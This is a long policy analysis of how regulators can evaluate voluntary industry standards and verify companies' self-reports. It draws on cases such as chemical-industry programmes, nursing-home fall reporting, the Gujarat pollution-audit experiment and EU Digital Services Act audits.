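An outcome can improve because of an outside trend rather than a voluntary standard. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), found that American chemical companies nearly halved their toxic emissions, weighted by how poisonous each chemical is, between 1987 and 1996. The industry's trade association ran a voluntary programme called Responsible Care for most of that time, but most firms never joined, and those firms improved too. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the general improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

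Companies also choose whether to sign up, so members may differ from non-members before they join. A clean company may join because membership requires little change, and a heavy polluter may join to deflect criticism. Some firms may join after an unusually bad year. King and Lenox note that a firm with an accidental release one year will probably improve the next, simply because the accident doesn't happen again.

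Companies sometimes promise changes they have already made, or at least planned. This is hard to notice when they measure progress from a date before the promise. For example, 16 American food manufacturers started the Healthy Weight Commitment in October 2009 and later pledged to sell a trillion fewer calories by 2012. *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments* explains that the companies measured the reduction from 2007, so any fall in the two years before the launch counted towards the pledge.

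Bad results are just as hard to interpret. A factory's emissions can rise because it has more orders. More careful reporting can also raise the recorded figures, as it can with online abuse. King and Lenox could not rule out that more careful reporting made members of Responsible Care look dirtier than they were.

A standard may also require things that barely affect the outcome. Responsible Care listed more than 100 management practices but set no limit on emissions. According to King and Lenox, a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less paper in its offices. A company could therefore comply fully while polluting as much as before.

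### Comparing members with non-members

To estimate the counterfactual, analysts often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change among members with the change among non-members over the same period. The numbers below are invented.

| | Emissions before | Emissions after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| Non-members | 100 | 65 | −35 |
| Members minus non-members | 0 | 5 | +5 |

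Members cut their emissions by 30%, which a trade association would probably advertise, but non-members cut theirs by 35%. If members would otherwise have matched non-members, their emissions would have fallen from 100 to 65 instead of 70, so membership is associated with a reduction that is 5 points smaller.

Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, write the same comparison as a regression, which in simplified form is

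emissions = α + β₁ × member + β₂ × after + β₃ × (member × after) + error

Here, "member" is 1 for companies in the programme and 0 for the rest, and "after" is 1 once the programme has begun and 0 before. In the example, α is 100, β₁ is 0 because both groups started at the same level, β₂ is −35, and β₃, the estimated effect of the programme, is +5. The regression gives the same answer as the table, and also provides a margin of error and lets analysts adjust for differences such as size and industry.

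The estimate is right only if the parallel-trends assumption holds: without the standard, members' average emissions would have changed by the same amount as non-members' did. The two groups can start at different levels. But if members had older plants and their emissions would have fallen only to 80 without the programme, then the programme cut their emissions by 10, and the estimate above has the wrong sign.

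Nobody can observe what members would have done without the standard, so no test can prove the assumption. Analysts can look for signs that it is false:

- They can plot both groups for several years before the standard began. If the gap between them was already widening, it might well have kept widening anyway.
- They can run a placebo test, which means pretending that the standard began two years early and using only data from before the real start. The estimate of β₃ should then be close to zero.
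- They can try a second comparison group. *The Impact of Pollution Prevention*, which uses data on 370,000 projects at American facilities, compares releases of the chemical a project targeted with other chemicals from the same facility, and also with the same chemical from other facilities in the industry. If both comparisons give similar answers, the result is more credible.

Matching can make the groups more alike initially. Griffiths and colleagues estimated each facility's probability of joining from its characteristics, then paired members with non-members that had a similar probability. Matching can only account for recorded characteristics, which probably don't include how much a plant's manager cares about pollution.

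The choice of unit can also determine the result. Suppose members' emissions fall from 200 tonnes to 130 while non-members' fall from 100 to 65. Both groups have cut 35%, so membership seems to make no difference. In tonnes, however, members have cut 70 and non-members 35, which looks like a large effect. Analysts should choose a unit before they see the results, especially if heavy polluters are more likely to join.

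Finally, the method needs a comparison group that the programme did not affect. In 2007 Ohio's environmental agency invited 100 of the state's largest polluters to join its Tox-Minus Initiative, and 44 accepted. Griffiths and colleagues found that the invitation led to a significant fall in air emissions whether or not the facility joined, perhaps because the letter showed companies that the regulator was watching. Simply comparing those that accepted with those that declined would have missed this effect. The problem is harder for Ofcom because it addressed its guidance to the whole industry at once and plans to report on both the companies that follow it and those that ignore it.

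### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry created Responsible Care in October 1989, after a decade of declining reputation. The worst event of that decade, the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt the programme. Members assessed their own progress once a year, and the programme did not require anyone else to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". At the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

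King and Lenox combined emissions reports with employment data for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. For each year and each narrow branch of the industry, they estimated the expected emissions for a facility of a given size, then scored each facility by how far its actual emissions were above or below that level. Firms with worse scores were more likely to be members, as were large firms and those with well-known names.

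Members then improved more slowly than non-members. In one of the firm-level models, the rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points a year after 1990, while members' rate rose by only about 2. The difference-in-differences is about 9 points a year in favour of non-members.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this number:

- The data covers only three years before the programme, which is too short to check properly for parallel trends.
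- When King and Lenox measured each firm against its own branch of the industry and allowed for permanent differences between firms, the effect of membership was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This version of the model can learn only from the few firms that joined or left after 1990.
- If members reported their emissions more fully in 1990, they may have looked dirtier than they were and had fewer easy cuts left to make.
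- Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the firms that stayed out and pushed them to improve, which would make a successful programme look like a failure.

The evidence seems good enough to reject the claim that joining made members cut their emissions faster than other firms. It is too weak to establish that joining slowed them down, and King and Lenox take much the same view. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, returned to the question, and Griffiths and colleagues report that the 2015 version also found no greater improvement among members. The industry replied in the Duke Chronicle that a new management system had replaced the old codes, and that members now had to follow a security programme with outside verification. The findings about the 1990s may therefore not apply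 to the later programme, though the reply does not rebut them.

### The dispute over the 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined, and they faced no penalty for dropping out. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) report in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* that, by the EPA's account, the country reached the 50% goal in 1994. But GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded in *Toxic Substances* (1994) that most of the reductions could not readily be credited to the programme, because substantial cuts had happened before it began or had come from companies that never joined.

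Other factors could also explain the decline. In a conference draft, *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, Bi and Khanna (2008) note that two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer and that an international treaty was already phasing them out. Releases of those two fell by 86% during the programme, compared with 40% for the rest. Companies also expected stricter rules on hazardous air pollutants, which gave them a reason to cut releases early.

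Economists have tried to separate the programme's effect from these other causes, with different results. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied firms in the chemical industry and found that joining led to a statistically significant fall in releases between 1991 and 1993. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises*, studied 19 groups of manufacturing industries up to 1995 and attributed the decline to an independent trend. As Bi and Khanna describe it, the earlier effect vanished once the 2007 study accounted for cuts made before the programme and for changes that affected all firms in a given year. This is a serious objection to the 1999 finding, but the two studies cover different industries and periods, so the second does not directly replicate the first. Innes and Sam (2008) also studied a broad range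 of manufacturers and found a reduction even after similar adjustments.

Part of the disagreement comes from how studies define a participant. The EPA counted a whole company as a participant if even one of its facilities had made a commitment. Bi and Khanna found that participating companies owned 5,832 facilities, of which only 1,033 had signed up. A study of whole firms therefore combines emissions from the committed facilities with those from the many more that made no commitment.

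Studies of individual facilities disagree as well. Bi and Khanna compared facilities that had signed up with the rest of a sample of 12,463, and estimated that releases fell at a 35% higher annual rate at those that had signed up. In their 2011 study, Vidovic and Khanna looked only at 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had joined, and found that those that had made their own commitment did no better than the rest.

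These two results can both be right. A company that has promised to cut its emissions can make the cuts at any of its plants, including those that made no commitment of their own. Vidovic and Khanna acknowledge this, and they chose their comparison to exclude the effect of good publicity for the parent company. Their result suggests that a plant's own commitment made little difference, but it can't show whether the company's commitment did. The programme probably achieved something in some industries, but much less than the headline fall in releases suggests.

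The answer can also depend on when the analyst measures outcomes. Griffiths and colleagues cite research on Climate Wise, another American programme, whose members improved at first but lost their advantage after one or two years. In the Strategic Goals Program, members initially did no better than non-members but did better later. A single assessment 18 months after a standard comes out, which is roughly what Ofcom plans, could overrate a programme like Climate Wise and underrate one like the Strategic Goals Program.

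### Promises companies were already keeping

England's Public Health Responsibility Deal is difficult to evaluate by comparing an outcome such as emissions, because its members made many different pledges. The government launched it in 2011 and invited businesses, public bodies and charities to make voluntary pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. According to *Comparative institutional analysis for public health*, the Health Secretary, Andrew Lansley, said this would secure "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation".

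Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015), in *Getting England to be more physically active*, evaluated four of the pledges on physical activity. They reviewed the evidence on whether the proposed measures work, then used signatories' published plans and progress reports to assess how likely it was that the pledges had motivated actions "that would not otherwise have taken place". This method addresses the counterfactual by asking what each signatory was already doing, and it needs no comparison group.

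Suppose signatories report 100 actions, 60 of which began before the companies signed. At most 40 actions can then be credited to the deal as new, and fewer if companies had already planned some of those. But a company may have expanded one of the other 60 because of its pledge, or kept one it would otherwise have dropped. The method depends on knowing when each action began, although signatories write their own progress reports and have little reason to mention that a scheme is old. A regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by asking each company, before it signs, to list what it already does and what it has budgeted for.

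*The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, a broader evaluation, found that most of the pledges companies chose were likely to have limited impact on health. Partners preferred giving consumers information to taking steps with better evidence behind them, such as restricting their own marketing. Industry had a strong position in the negotiations, with 16 of the 21 seats on the main steering group. A signatory could have kept all its pledges without noticeably improving anyone's health, so health statistics would not have distinguished it from one that did nothing.

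### Harms too rare to count

All these evaluations measured outcomes that occur often enough to track every year. The Bhopal disaster was a major reason for Responsible Care, but King and Lenox measured routine emissions because accidents are too rare to provide much information about a firm. Their results therefore don't show whether the programme made another Bhopal less likely.

A short calculation shows how little a clean record can prove. Suppose a severe event has probability p each time a company does something risky, and that each occasion, or trial, is independent of the others. The chance of getting through n trials without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

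upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large

If p were any higher, a clean record would have been a surprise, with less than a 5% chance of happening.

| Trials without an event | 95% upper bound on the rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

If an AI developer has released 20 models without a catastrophe, that record alone does not rule out a risk of 13.9% per release. The true risk may be far lower, but showing that it is below 1% would take 299 releases without a catastrophe, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take almost 3,000.

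It is also hard to tell a careful company from a careless one. If the careful company has a 0.1% chance of a disaster each year and the careless one has a 1% chance, the careful company will get through 20 years without a disaster 98% of the time, and the careless one 82% of the time. Someone who thought a company was equally likely to be either, and then learned that it had a clean record over those 20 years, should raise the probability that it is the careful one only from 50% to about 55%. A disaster would be much stronger evidence, since it is about nine times as likely at the careless company, but that evidence would come only after the harm had happened.

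Real trials are seldom independent or alike. If each new AI model is more capable than the last, the early releases may reveal little about the next one. Combining the records of many companies increases the sample size, but the result is an average. If there are no disasters in 400 company-years, the upper bound on the average risk is about 0.75% a year, but one company's risk could still be much higher.

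### Near misses as a substitute

Regulators can instead count near misses and other precursor events, meaning smaller failures that could have led to the severe harm. The reasoning depends on a simple product:

rate of severe harm = rate of precursors × chance that a precursor becomes severe

If a chemical plant has 40 small leaks a year and one leak in 2,000 grows into a major accident, the plant can expect a major accident about once in 50 years. If a new safety standard reduces the leaks to 20 a year and nothing else changes, the risk of a major accident halves. A regulator can see the drop in leaks within a year or two, but might have to wait centuries to see a drop in major accidents.

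The condition that nothing else changes is hard to meet. The plant may have fixed only the easy leaks, which were never likely to grow. Each of the remaining 20 could then have a one in 1,000 chance of becoming severe, leaving the risk of a major accident unchanged. Precursors predict severe harm only if the two share causes and the measures that prevent small failures also prevent large ones. Fewer slips and falls at the plant would be weak evidence of a lower risk of major accidents if those accidents come from corroded pipes.

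Analysts also need to estimate the chance that a precursor becomes severe. Where an industry has had enough major accidents, they can estimate it from past cases. Otherwise they have to calculate it from the failure rates of the safeguards. If an alarm fails one time in 10, a shut-off valve one time in 20 and an emergency crew one time in 10, all three fail together one time in 2,000, provided that the failures are independent. But a cut to the maintenance and training budget could weaken all three at once, making a joint failure much more likely. Analysts can't check such an estimate against past cases if the harm has never occurred, as is true of most of the catastrophes that AI developers' safety frameworks address.

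Counts of near misses, like counts of online abuse, depend on how willing people are to report them. A regulator should therefore check whether detection or reporting has changed before treating a lower count as good news, especially if it ranks companies by that count.

The American nuclear industry combines its records with direct inspection. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who considers the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Accident counts alone could hardly confirm that claim, but the institute assesses the plants itself. It had twice passed its assessment to the government regulator, which inspected the plants and ordered one to shut down. Both bodies could therefore learn that a plant was falling short before an accident happened.

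## Checking what companies report about themselves

A company usually knows about its near misses, test records and staffing levels before anyone else, and outsiders may never learn about them. A regulator that wants this information usually has to start with the company's own report and then work out how far to trust it. Researchers have measured the accuracy of such reports from American nursing homes and Indian factories. In both industries, a large share of the reports were wrong, mostly in the company's favour.

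### Four faults and the evidence that exposes them

Suppose a social media company answers Ofcom's questions about its red teaming. The answers could mislead Ofcom in four ways.

| Fault | Example | Evidence that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The company leaves out three serious weaknesses that its testers found | A list of weaknesses that someone else keeps, such as outside researchers |
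| Favourable definition | It counts an automated scan as red teaming | The written definition and the test records, so that Ofcom can recount under its own definition |
| Selective timing | It describes the one month in which it hired outside testers | Continuous records, or checks on dates the company can't predict |
| False statement | It claims to have fixed a weakness that is still open | A repeat of the test |

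A company could commit three of the four faults, all except making a false statement, without writing anything untrue, so making a director sign the answers is only a limited safeguard. The faults also overlap. If the form asks for the number of serious weaknesses and the company writes two instead of five, it has both left something out and made a false statement.

A check designed for one fault can miss another. Ofcom could repeat the tests on every weakness the company listed and learn whether the repairs were real, but it would not find a weakness that the company kept off the list.

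### Serious falls in American nursing homes

The US government publishes quality scores for nursing homes on a website now called Care Compare, based partly on data the homes report themselves. Staff fill in a standard assessment of each resident, which includes whether the resident has fallen and how serious any injury was. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the website, uses the answers to calculate each home's rate of falls with major injury. Homes that report more of these falls get worse scores.

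Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020), in *Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement*, checked these answers against hospital bills. Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people, receives a claim from the hospital whenever it pays for a patient's stay, and the claim records the diagnosis and often the cause. The researchers linked the two sources in four steps:

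1. They searched claims from 2011 to September 2015 for patients with both an accidental fall and a major injury, such as a fracture.
2. They used each patient's Medicare identifier to find those whom a nursing home had discharged to hospital no more than a day earlier.
3. They kept only patients who went back to the same home within a day of leaving hospital, so that the home could hardly be unaware of the injury.
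4. They checked whether the home's discharge assessment recorded a fall with major injury.

This produced 150,828 falls that the homes should have reported. The homes had reported 57.5% of them, and the rate of under-reporting follows directly:

under-reporting = 1 − (falls in both sources ÷ falls in the hospital claims) = 42.5%

The formula covers only falls that put someone in hospital, and it depends on the hospital data being right. If 5% of the claims were not for falls in the home, and the homes had correctly left them out, the true reporting rate would be about 60.5%, which is not much better. It would be worse if hospitals tended to miss the same falls as the homes, because comparing the two sources could not reveal those falls. Sanghavi and colleagues think the omissions in the two sources are unlikely to be strongly linked, because hospitals and homes keep separate records and have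 different incentives.

Staff completing the assessment first record whether the resident fell at all and then how serious the injuries were, so two of the faults can be separated. The study's figures imply that homes recorded no fall at all in about 23% of the cases, which is omission, and a fall but no major injury in another 19%. Some of that second group may be favourable classification. Staff may also not have known how bad the injury was when the resident left, although homes have 14 days to submit the form and can correct it later.

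Homes were much better at reporting falls they couldn't be blamed for. They recorded 94.3% of the serious falls that residents had in the month before moving in, even though staff had to learn of these from families and medical records. This suggests that incentives matter, but the researchers mention another possible explanation, that homes have better procedures for admissions than for discharges.

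The published fall rates were a poor guide for comparing homes. Their correlation with rates based on hospital claims was only 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. If every home had hidden the same share of its falls, families could still have used the published rates to compare homes. The overall star ratings were no better guide to falls. Of the homes in the worst fifth for serious falls according to the hospital data, 53% had four or five stars, compared with 47% in the best fifth. The overall rating includes inspections and staffing, so it shouldn't be expected to follow falls closely, but a family worried about falls would have learned almost nothing from it.

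Two later studies found much the same problem. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (Sanghavi and Chen, 2023) looked at long-term residents of 13,179 nursing homes from 2011 to 2017. The homes reported 60.0% of serious falls and 67.7% of severe pressure ulcers. Those that reported fewer than half of their falls had slightly better quality ratings than those that reported more than 80% (3.69 stars against 3.52). In states where homes reported more of their falls, homes tended to report fewer of their ulcers, so accurate reporting on one measure is not a good reason to trust reporting on another.

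The most recent figures come from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) found that homes did not report 18,369 of 42,236 such falls between July 2022 and June 2023. The unreported share ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC, and the homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report falls. The inspectors did not determine why falls went unreported, so the 43% figure does not measure how often homes lied. CMS agreed to make the data more complete and to look at other measures with the same weakness, but HHS OIG still lists both recommendations as unimplemented.

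Earlier official checks had compared the assessments with medical records. In 2014, for example, CMS examined up to ten residents in each of 25 homes that had volunteered, and 26% of the assessments it reviewed disagreed with the medical record about a fall with major injury. Sanghavi and colleagues point out that such checks started from the homes' own assessments and may have missed falls that those assessments left out. To find omissions, an investigator has to start from a list that the company did not write. For online abuse, Ofcom could take a sample of a helpline's cases in which women had reported an intimate image to a platform, and check how many appear in the platform's records.

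### Staffing in the two weeks before an inspection

Nursing homes also used to report their own staffing levels. According to California Healthline, the government based its ratings on what homes reported for the two weeks before an inspection. The main problem was that homes could sometimes guess when inspectors would come and bring in extra staff beforehand. Since April 2018 the government has calculated the ratings from daily payroll reports instead.

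Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski, researchers at Harvard and Vanderbilt, compared the two systems using a year of payroll data from 15,399 homes. *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*, an article in the trade publication McKnight's, reports that 70% of homes had claimed higher staffing under the old system than their payroll data showed. If the differences were random, about half would have done so. The study also found a large drop in staffing at weekends (Vanderbilt University Medical Center, *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes*, 2019), which a fortnightly average could not have shown.

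Medicare cautioned that the two systems cover different periods and count hours under different rules, so some homes could have reported honestly both times and still got different results. Sanghavi and colleagues, however, cite the staffing study as evidence of manipulation around inspectors' visits.

Payroll data isn't fully independent either, since the homes still submit it. HHS OIG describes the new system as one "containing self-reported provider data". But cheating is now harder, because a home that wants to look well staffed has to employ more people all year or falsify daily records that somebody could compare with wages and tax returns. In the last three months of 2017, a quarter of homes reported at least one day with no registered nurse at work. They probably wouldn't have reported this on the old form, which covered only their best two weeks.

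### Auditors who depend on their clients

A regulator that can't check every report itself may require companies to hire an auditor. In most audit markets the company chooses the auditor and pays the fee, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Such patterns are suggestive, but they can't show what would happen if somebody else chose and paid the auditor.

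Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test that directly. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed an audit every year. An auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the regulator. A factory that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

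In practice, everyone involved considered the audits unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were paid too little to have taken all the measurements they reported.

### The Gujarat experiment

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules and left the rest in the ordinary system. The new rules had four parts:

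- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so factories could not shop around for a lenient one.
- A central pool of money, rather than the factory, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges carried out back-checks. A back-check is a second, independent measurement of a sample of what was reported, made to find false reports. The colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
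- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of factories in the ordinary system, whose auditors had not been warned of a possible check. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with a second team's measurements under both sets of rules.

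| Readings within the legal limit | Ordinary system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

In the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced that share by about 80%. Pollution levels can change within a couple of weeks, so a single mismatch doesn't prove that an auditor cheated. But such changes alone would produce errors in both directions.

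The false readings clustered just below the limit. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors in the ordinary system put 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, while back-checks found only 19% in that range. Auditors seem to have preferred a result that passed without attracting attention. Under the new rules, auditors put 39% of factories in that range and back-checks found 14%, so some false reporting continued. Regulators can look for similar bunching in any self-reports that have a pass mark, but bunching alone doesn't prove false reporting, since a factory might really aim to finish just under the limit.

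Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The researchers compared each firm's reports under the two sets and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. The evidence therefore doesn't support the explanation that better auditors simply joined the new scheme.

About six months after the last audits, a survey team measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how much readings normally vary). Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty factories in the ordinary system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

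Despite the drop in pollution, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest factories made almost all the cuts, and most of them were still over the limit afterwards. They probably cut the most because the regulator was more likely to punish them if their pollution was reported honestly. It threatened to close factories or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

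For this reason, the result on pollution may not apply to voluntary standards. A regulator could use better audits to identify companies that ignore its guidance, but without a penalty, those companies may not change unless publicity pushes them to.

### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced the reform as a package, and the sample was too small to test its parts separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, the back-checks or the bonus for accuracy.

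The bonus started a year later than the other changes, which provides some weaker evidence about its effect. Reported pollution at factories under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while reports from the ordinary system stayed flat. But no group kept the first-year rules for comparison, so something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks helped, because auditors became more accurate at factories in the ordinary system after one of their clients had received a back-check.

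Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could pocket the higher pay or share it with the factory. Even with back-checks, auditors who were not randomly assigned would have a reason to be lenient, because a reputation for leniency attracts clients. This argument is plausible economic reasoning, not an experimental result. A regulator that can afford only one of the four parts should be cautious about expecting an 80% reduction.

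The package also did nothing about factories that filed no audit. Each year, between 26% and 36% of the factories in each group submitted none, and the researchers suspect that especially dirty ones were among them. Back-checks can't catch these factories because there is no report to check, so the regulator has to compare the audits it receives with a list of factories that were required to submit one.

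### How many claims to check

Back-checks cost money, so it helps to know how few will do. Suppose a fraction f of a company's claims are false and an auditor checks n of them at random. If each check reliably recognises a false claim,

chance of finding at least one false claim = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 0.10 and n = 22, this is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. The table shows how many checks are needed for other values.

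| Share of claims that are false | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |

The total number of claims hardly affects how many need checking, unless the company makes so few that the sample includes a large part of them. A sample of 22 works about as well for a company with 5,000 claims as for one with 500. In Gujarat, where 29% of readings in the ordinary system falsely showed compliance, seven independent checks would have had about a 91% chance of finding at least one false reading.

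The chance of finding a false claim depends on the quality of the check. If 10% of claims are false and a checker recognises only half of the false ones it examines, 22 checks have a 68% chance of finding one, rather than 90%. This is a concern for claims such as "we tested this feature thoroughly", because the testing is much harder to repeat than a wastewater reading. A clean result has the same limits as a record free of disasters. Finding nothing wrong in 22 claims makes a false rate above 10% unlikely, but is consistent with a rate of 3%.

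All of this assumes that the sample is random. Suppose a company makes 200 claims, of which 20 are false, and picks the 22 that the auditor will examine. If it knows which claims are false, it will pick only true ones, and the chance of finding a false claim falls from about 90% to zero. Increasing the sample would not help unless it exceeded 180, the number of true claims.

More often a company controls part of the selection:

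- The company proposes 12 claims as representative examples and the auditor draws 10 at random. Only the 10 are a real test, and they have about a 65% chance of exposing a false claim.
- The company withholds 50 claims as confidential, and these include 16 of the 20 false ones. The auditor draws 22 at random from the remaining 150, and now has less than an even chance of finding any of the four false claims that are left.

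The second case is easy to miss because the auditor can truthfully describe the sample as random. An auditor should therefore ask for the complete list of claims, draw the sample itself, wait as long as possible before telling the company which claims it drew, and publish what share of the list it was not allowed to check.

### Audits of voluntary commitments in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act applies auditing to voluntary standards on a large scale. Very large online platforms and search engines can choose whether to sign a code of conduct, but if one signs, Article 37 requires the annual audit of its legal obligations to cover its commitments under the code too. The company chooses, contracts with and pays its auditor, so it has the same power over the auditor as a factory in Gujarat's ordinary system.

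The auditor reaches a conclusion on each obligation and each commitment, according to the European Commission, and then gives one opinion on compliance with the Act and a separate opinion on each code. A platform could therefore pass on the law and fail on a code it joined voluntarily. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a copy of that part of the Act, lists three kinds of opinion. The Commission's detailed audit rules, in the copy on Eurlexa, explain the first two:

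- "Positive" means that the auditor has concluded, with a reasonable level of assurance, that the platform complied. Assurance is the degree of confidence an auditor's conclusion justifies, given the evidence the auditor could see.
- "Positive with comments" means the same, except that the auditor has remarks about the benchmarks or suggests improvements that would not change the conclusion.
- "Negative" means that the platform fell short.

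After anything other than a positive opinion, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a date for completing them.

The benchmarks are a weak point because the platform supplies them and can choose favourable definitions. For example, if a platform's benchmark for the EU hate speech code treated an automatic acknowledgement of a notice as a review, an auditor could accurately confirm that the platform had met the benchmark. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts these benchmarks among the few useful disclosures in the first reports. That seems right, because readers need to see a definition to object to it.

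An auditor with access to internal systems can also answer questions that outsiders can't. In the 2025 test of the hate speech code, INACH and the Commission reached opposite conclusions about YouTube, probably because INACH could see only whether YouTube had replied. An auditor could take a random sample of notices and look up when YouTube reviewed each one. The sample would be better taken from the records of the organisations that sent the notices, because the auditor could then find any that were missing from YouTube's own log.

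### What the first audits found

Nineteen providers published the first round of audit reports at the end of 2024. For the second round, the trade journal Compact (2026) counts negative overall opinions for 19 platforms, a positive opinion for Stripchat and a positive opinion with comments for Snapchat. The results for individual obligations look far better and have improved.

| Conclusion | First round | Second round |
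|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

These figures are consistent if failing one obligation is enough for a negative overall opinion. Suppose an audit covers 40 obligations and a platform has an independent 6% chance of failing each. The platform would then fail at least one 92% of the time, close to the 19 out of 21 that Compact reports. The overall opinion is therefore almost useless for comparing platforms, since a platform that fails one minor obligation gets the same result as one that fails ten important ones. To compare them, readers have to go through the individual conclusions.

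The negative opinions at least show that auditors will criticise the companies that pay them. In Gujarat's ordinary system, by contrast, auditors passed 93% of factories on particulates, although the back-checks found 59% were over the limit. Platforms' auditors could still be lenient on the most damaging points while marking a platform down on smaller ones. The drop in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% could mean that platforms improved, that they supplied easier benchmarks or that auditors became more accommodating. In a November 2025 policy brief on the EU's voluntary codes, the think tank interface complains that there is no consistent way to evaluate the audits' quality.

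The Commission could use back-checks. Platforms would still hire their own auditors, but a second team would repeat a random sample of the tests, starting with those that led to positive conclusions. The Gujarat experiment can't show how well back-checks would work alone, because it combined them with random assignment of auditors and central payment. But the Commission would at least learn how often the two teams disagreed and whether the errors favoured the platforms.

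## Publishing results about named companies

A regulator that can't fine a company for ignoring a voluntary standard can still tell the public about it. Ofcom's plan for 2027 relies on companies caring about what the public is told. Researchers have studied public reports on hospitals, restaurants and heart surgery, and all three kinds of report seem to have changed what providers did. In heart surgery, the change probably harmed some patients.

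### How a report could change conduct

| Who reacts | What they do | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Leave companies with poor results | They see the report, understand it and have a better option |
| Managers | Improve results to protect the company's name | They expect people whose opinion matters to them to see the report and remember it |
| Investors, insurers and other business partners | Withdraw money or contracts | Poor results threaten their profits or their own reputations |
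| Legislators | Pass a binding rule | They find the results alarming and have the time and votes to act |

In *Hospital Performance Reports*, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005) add the simpler possibility that managers improve because they learn they are doing badly. If so, a private letter would work as well as a public report and cause less resentment. To find out whether publicity itself matters, researchers need to compare companies named publicly with companies given the same information privately.

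### Hospitals in Wisconsin

In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers in Madison, Wisconsin, that buys health care jointly, published a report on 24 hospitals. It rated their deaths and complications as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected, and listed the best performers first. The local newspaper carried the report as an insert, and employers sent it to their staff. The ratings used state data, so hospitals could not avoid being rated by declining to cooperate.

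In *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003) randomly divided the state's other 98 general hospitals into two groups. One group received a private report on its own results and the other received no report. About nine months later, the researchers asked hospitals in all three groups what they were doing to improve.

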